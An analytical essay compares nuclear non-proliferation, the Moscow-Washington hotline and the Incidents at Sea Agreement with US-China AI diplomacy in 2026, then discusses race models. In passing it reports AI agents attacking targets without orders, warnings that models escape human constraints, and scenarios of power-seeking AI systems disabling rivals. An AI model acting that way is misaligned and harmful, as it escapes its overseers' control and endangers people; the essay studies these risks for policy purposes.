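The American and Soviet governments both expected to lose influence and safety if more countries got nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s, and China's first test in 1964 made that seem more likely. The Soviets were especially afraid of a nuclear-armed West Germany, and the main obstacle to a nonproliferation treaty was an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germans would serve. After the United States gave up the plan, the two governments agreed on the treaty's central wording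 and presented identical drafts in August 1967.

In a 2015 paper, Coe and Vaynman described the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as collusion between the superpowers, each of which could restrain its own partners more easily if the other did the same. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium, and later made Taiwan close a research reactor. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test, and Western pressure helped to prevent it. South Africa still built six bombs in secret, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

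The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's failures often involved countries that a great power had reasons to protect. In 1969, the United States stopped pressing Israel to sign. It continued to aid Pakistan through most of the 1980s, when it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. China has limited the pressure on North Korea, which joined the treaty, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India rejected the treaty as unfair because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

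India's 1974 nuclear test led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. In 1975, seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, met in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. France took part although it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A suppliers' group for AI chips could likewise include countries that would never sign an agreement to pause AI development.

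The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules had large gaps. Its members did not agree to require inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities until 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, and they exempted India in 2008 at the urging of the United States. The rules also did little about knowledge that had already leaked. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Open-weight models spread even more easily, because a model file can be used at once, while someone with a centrifuge design still has to build the centrifuge.

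The two superpowers were also reluctant to use force together. In 1963 Kennedy's envoy sounded out Moscow about acting against China's nuclear programme, and Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites and got a discouraging response. Both had reasons to want the programme stopped, but at different times. Israel acted alone when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack pushed Iraq into a secret and much more determined weapons programme.

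Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason, though many countries never wanted the bomb. For AI, this record supports an agreement to keep dangerous capabilities from third countries and terrorists, which would not require the United States or China to stop its own AI work. Such an agreement would be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because China now gains users and influence by publishing AI models, whereas by 1968 neither superpower gained much from giving other countries the bomb.

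The record of nuclear non-proliferation offers less support for an agreement that must never fail. Four countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty have nuclear weapons, and the rest of the world has lived with that for decades. Scher and colleagues consider one superintelligence built by an outsider as dangerous as a full nuclear war. If they are right, an AI agreement that worked only as well as the non-proliferation system would fail far too often.

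## Safety measures that rivals can take without a dominant power

A safety measure can be useful without binding everyone. A company that protects its models from theft is better off even if its rivals are careless, and two governments can warn each other about accidents while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Measures like these can work no matter who is ahead or who makes the chips, but they don't stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

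| Measure | What a country gains by acting alone | What it needs from others | Main risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | thieves and spies can't copy its models | nothing | open-weight models; misuse by the owner |
| Domestic safety law | protection from its own companies | nothing, if the rules cost little time | a reckless developer abroad |
| Defences against misuse | protection from attackers anywhere | little, unless attackers can buy what they need elsewhere | attacks nobody prepared for |
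| Human control of nuclear and major military decisions | fewer attacks launched by mistake | nothing, though it can't check the rival's promise | people who approve a machine's bad advice |
| Incident channel | nothing | someone who answers, and a rough idea of what to report | the incident itself |

None of the five measures requires a lead, a chokepoint or records of who owns which chips. An incident channel requires a limited shared standard, because both governments have to recognise an incident when it happens. Only some of the defences against misuse require leverage over those who refuse to take part.

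### Precautions that pay by themselves

In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal a model and defined five levels of security, from one that keeps out amateurs to one that should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They thought no developer could reach the highest level yet.

The American and Chinese governments both want to keep the strongest models away from terrorists and criminals. In May 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described this as the focus of planned talks with China, according to Semafor. People can misuse a model outside the country that built it, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, so each country benefits if the other guards its models well. American officials once reasoned similarly about nuclear weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton of the Pentagon publicly described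 the electronic locks that stop anyone without a code from arming a bomb, partly in the hope that Moscow would copy them.

But each government may also want its own spies to be able to get into rivals' AI projects. Mutual sabotage, as Hendrycks and Khoja defend it, works best when security is weak, and this measure would strengthen security.

A domestic safety law protects people from AI companies in their own country. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Such a law is worthwhile whatever the rival does only if it causes little delay. Gan's cap on the leader's monthly risk, for example, backfired because it let the follower almost catch up. Rules on security, testing and accident reports should delay a developer far less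 than a cap would.

Defences against misuse include fixing software flaws, screening orders for synthetic DNA and watching for new diseases. They help even against misuse of open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, drawing on work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, explain why greater effort by both sides may favour attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search at random and equally hard. If each finds 10 percent, the attackers will know about 9 flaws that the defenders have missed. That number rises to 25 if each finds half, and falls to 1 if each finds 99 percent. Better AI tools could therefore make attacks easier for a while before they make software much safer.

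Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, since a vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software patch. DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but a customer rejected by one supplier may find another in a different bloc. Each bloc can also stockpile masks, which are useful whether or not its rivals screen orders.

Human control over nuclear weapons also serves the country that keeps it, because no government wants its own software to start a war. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wants the two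 countries to agree on red lines instead. Under such an agreement, AI could still analyse the warnings, and an officer with a few minutes to decide might trust it more than Petrov trusted his system.

### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

The US and China held their first government talks on AI in May 2024, which produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Trump and Xi agreed to hold a new dialogue at their May 2026 meeting in Beijing, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Officials then discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

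After the visit, each government published its own list of results: the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
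| Purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits | the same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | none | none |

The White House said the United States and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese text, however, uses only "AI". Trump uses the new term for AI in general, so the difference probably has no practical effect, but it suggests that the governments never settled on a common text.

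The missing definition matters more. American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). These could include a stolen model, a cyberattack by AI agents or a laboratory briefly losing control of a system. In mid-November it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

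A channel would help most when an accident looks like an attack. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network without orders, much as OpenAI's agents attacked unrelated targets in the Hugging Face incident, Beijing might suspect the American government. Tsinghua CISS warns of this kind of misreading. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that in the United States many competing private companies develop AI, which was not true of nuclear weapons. Washington can therefore pass on a warning only if these companies quickly report accidents to the government.

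The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said it must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, with the US-China dialogue running alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

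### The Shenzhen guardrails

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans for November in a speech on the 10th. He expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

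Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum should be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulations to suppress AI. The public record is mostly such remarks, and neither government seems to have published results from a working session of the dialogue.

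The next day Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any" military decision AI makes, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). In the longer quotation in Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026), he added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target and a ship's automatic missile defences, but the second might not cover either. By late November the two governments had not explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

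Some analysts would keep the US-China dialogue narrow. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend exchanging technical practices without negotiating a deal or discussing export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that one or two years of work will produce several narrow measures, starting with ones against cyberattacks and biological misuse.

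The journalist Sebastian Mallaby thinks Washington should consider loosening chip export controls in exchange for a safety pact with China, and the consultant Paul Triolo argues that openly trying to hold China back makes technical talks harder, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. Washington announced its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which still went ahead. Limited cooperation can evidently survive some economic conflict, though a deal that required inspections might not.

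### The Manchester Compact and Chinese warnings

Britain wants to involve more countries. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always control AI, in a speech his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

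The compact could supply a common definition of an incident, which the American and Chinese texts lack. But Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any version that Washington signs will probably consist of principles. Business Quarter reports that Burnham has also put international principles ahead of a British AI law. Britain could pass such a law without other governments' consent, which the compact needs.

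Chinese official writing on AI risk became more alarmed in the same month. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to a post on the forum LessWrong. The essay is some evidence against Kokotajlo's view that Chinese leaders don't take loss of control very seriously. It doesn't commit Beijing to any action, but a government that fears losing control of its own models has a reason to take precautions without being asked.

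### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened that August. It carried written messages by teleprinter, which gave leaders time to think and reduced the danger of a bad translation.

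Moscow first used its hotline to Washington in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its neighbours. The two leaders exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the ship.

The hotline did not limit weapons, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and 1986. The hotline also left each government free to decide what to report. The two governments did not promise until September 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The AI channel still has no rule requiring this kind of notice.

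A communication link is also useless if one side doesn't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary. Governments also hide accidents that embarrass them. The Soviet Union took more than two days to publicly admit the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, and by then Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. A laboratory accident with an AI model might leave nothing that other countries could detect.

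### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet warships often harassed each other during the Cold War. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, the two navies promised to stay clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions, and not aim guns or missiles at each other's ships in mock attacks. Officers met every year to review complaints.

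Dangerous encounters became less common, and the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success for arms control" in 1985. Neither navy had to trust the other much, because a captain who caused a collision put his own ship at risk. The agreement did not limit the number of ships in either navy, their weapons or where they sailed on the high seas. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ships in a part of the Black Sea where the two governments disagreed about the Americans' right to sail.

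The United States and China agreed on similar rules for ships and aircraft in 2014 and 2015. The Pentagon nonetheless counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023. Beijing objects to the flights themselves, so it may see some danger to the pilots as useful. Thin agreements work when both sides want to avoid an accident, but tend to fail when one side uses the risk of one to apply pressure.

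The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is also hard to verify. A captain can see whether a gun is pointing at his ship, but not whether a person or a program aimed it. The two governments could more easily agree on visible behaviour, such as how close unmanned ships and aircraft may come to crewed ones.

### The case for several powers

All of these measures leave several powers in place, each free to build dangerous AI. Some writers think this is safer than one dominant coalition because rivals can limit one another's abuses. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues argue that a small group with loyal AI systems would no longer need the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped past coups. If such a group controlled a dominant coalition, no outside power could resist it. But rivals are a weaker check on what a government does at home. In the AI Futures Project's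 war game, for example, an American dictator divided the world with Xi Jinping.

Several powers may also make different mistakes. The type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl had a design flaw that Western reactors didn't share, so countries with other designs didn't have to fix it, although the fallout still crossed their borders.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply a related argument to AI systems that seek power for themselves. If each such system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single dominant one gives humanity a 10 percent chance. If there are many systems, about a tenth would share human values, and people might survive as part of a coalition with them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many systems to one, but warn that a long conflict among the systems could kill people as bystanders.

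The table uses the same arithmetic to show humanity's chance of a safe outcome when powers each build their own AI, assuming they fail independently.

| Chance that each power's AI is safe | One power | Three powers, one safe AI is enough | Three powers, two are enough | Three powers, all must be safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | 97% | 73% |

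Having more powers makes the world safer if a safe AI can contain an unsafe one, but more dangerous if a single failure is fatal. Defences against misuse make containment more likely. Containment also depends on the AIs failing independently, which is doubtful while developers copy one another. A follower that relies mostly on copying, as in Gan's main case, would probably inherit the leader's mistakes. Blocs that shared fewer methods would make more varied mistakes, but this helps only if the world can survive one of them.

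A world of several rival powers may not last. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first AI permanently disables the second if it can complete its attack before the second catches up and prepares a defence. If the same applies to countries, one that is three months behind would lose to any such attack that took less than three months, however quickly it could prepare a defence. But countries with nuclear weapons are harder to disable than computer systems.

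### Race models and the case for fewer competitors

The case against having several powers is that they race each other. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's *s*.

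A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's *enmity*, or how much it minds losing. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can match the leader by cutting its own safety to *s* − *Δ*. The second team prefers this to losing if *s* − *Δ* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently if *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that gives the second team no reason to make that cut, which is *s* = *Δ*/*e*, or full safety if its lead is larger than *e*.

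If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, this formula gives the following average chances of disaster.

| Number of teams | Low enmity (*e* = 0.1) | Medium (*e* = 0.5) | Complete (*e* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 14% | 53% | 75% |
| 5 | 22% | 67% | 83% |

Extra teams generally raise the risk in the model because they narrow the expected gap between first and second place. But if teams know only their own capability, and skill matters much more than skimping on safety, an extra team can lower the risk, because the winner is more likely to be skilled enough to win while being careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that risk can rise when teams know more about one another, which should worry supporters of full research transparency.

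The model favours a single team partly by assumption. In the model, a team with no rivals chooses full safety, which removes all danger, but nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely at any speed. The model also leaves out what the winner does with its power. A dominant coalition would also contain more than one team. American companies race one another now, and they would continue under American dominance unless their government stopped them.

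People who think that alignment can be solved with enough time, and that one careless developer could kill everyone, have good reason to want fewer competitors, but only if the remaining power would take that time and could be trusted afterwards. People who think alignment might fail however slowly developers go, or who fear a dominant power more than misaligned AI, have better reason to want several powers, provided that the world could survive one of them failing to align its AI.

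In the race model, enmity matters more than the number of competitors. Five teams with low enmity face a 22 percent chance of disaster, while two with complete enmity face a 67 percent chance. Halving the enmity between two fierce rivals lowers the risk by 25 percentage points, while removing one of three fierce rivals lowers it by 8. A credible promise not to use advanced AI to disarm or overthrow the loser might make a rival's victory more acceptable, which a hotline does not do. Neither Washington nor Beijing has made such a promise.
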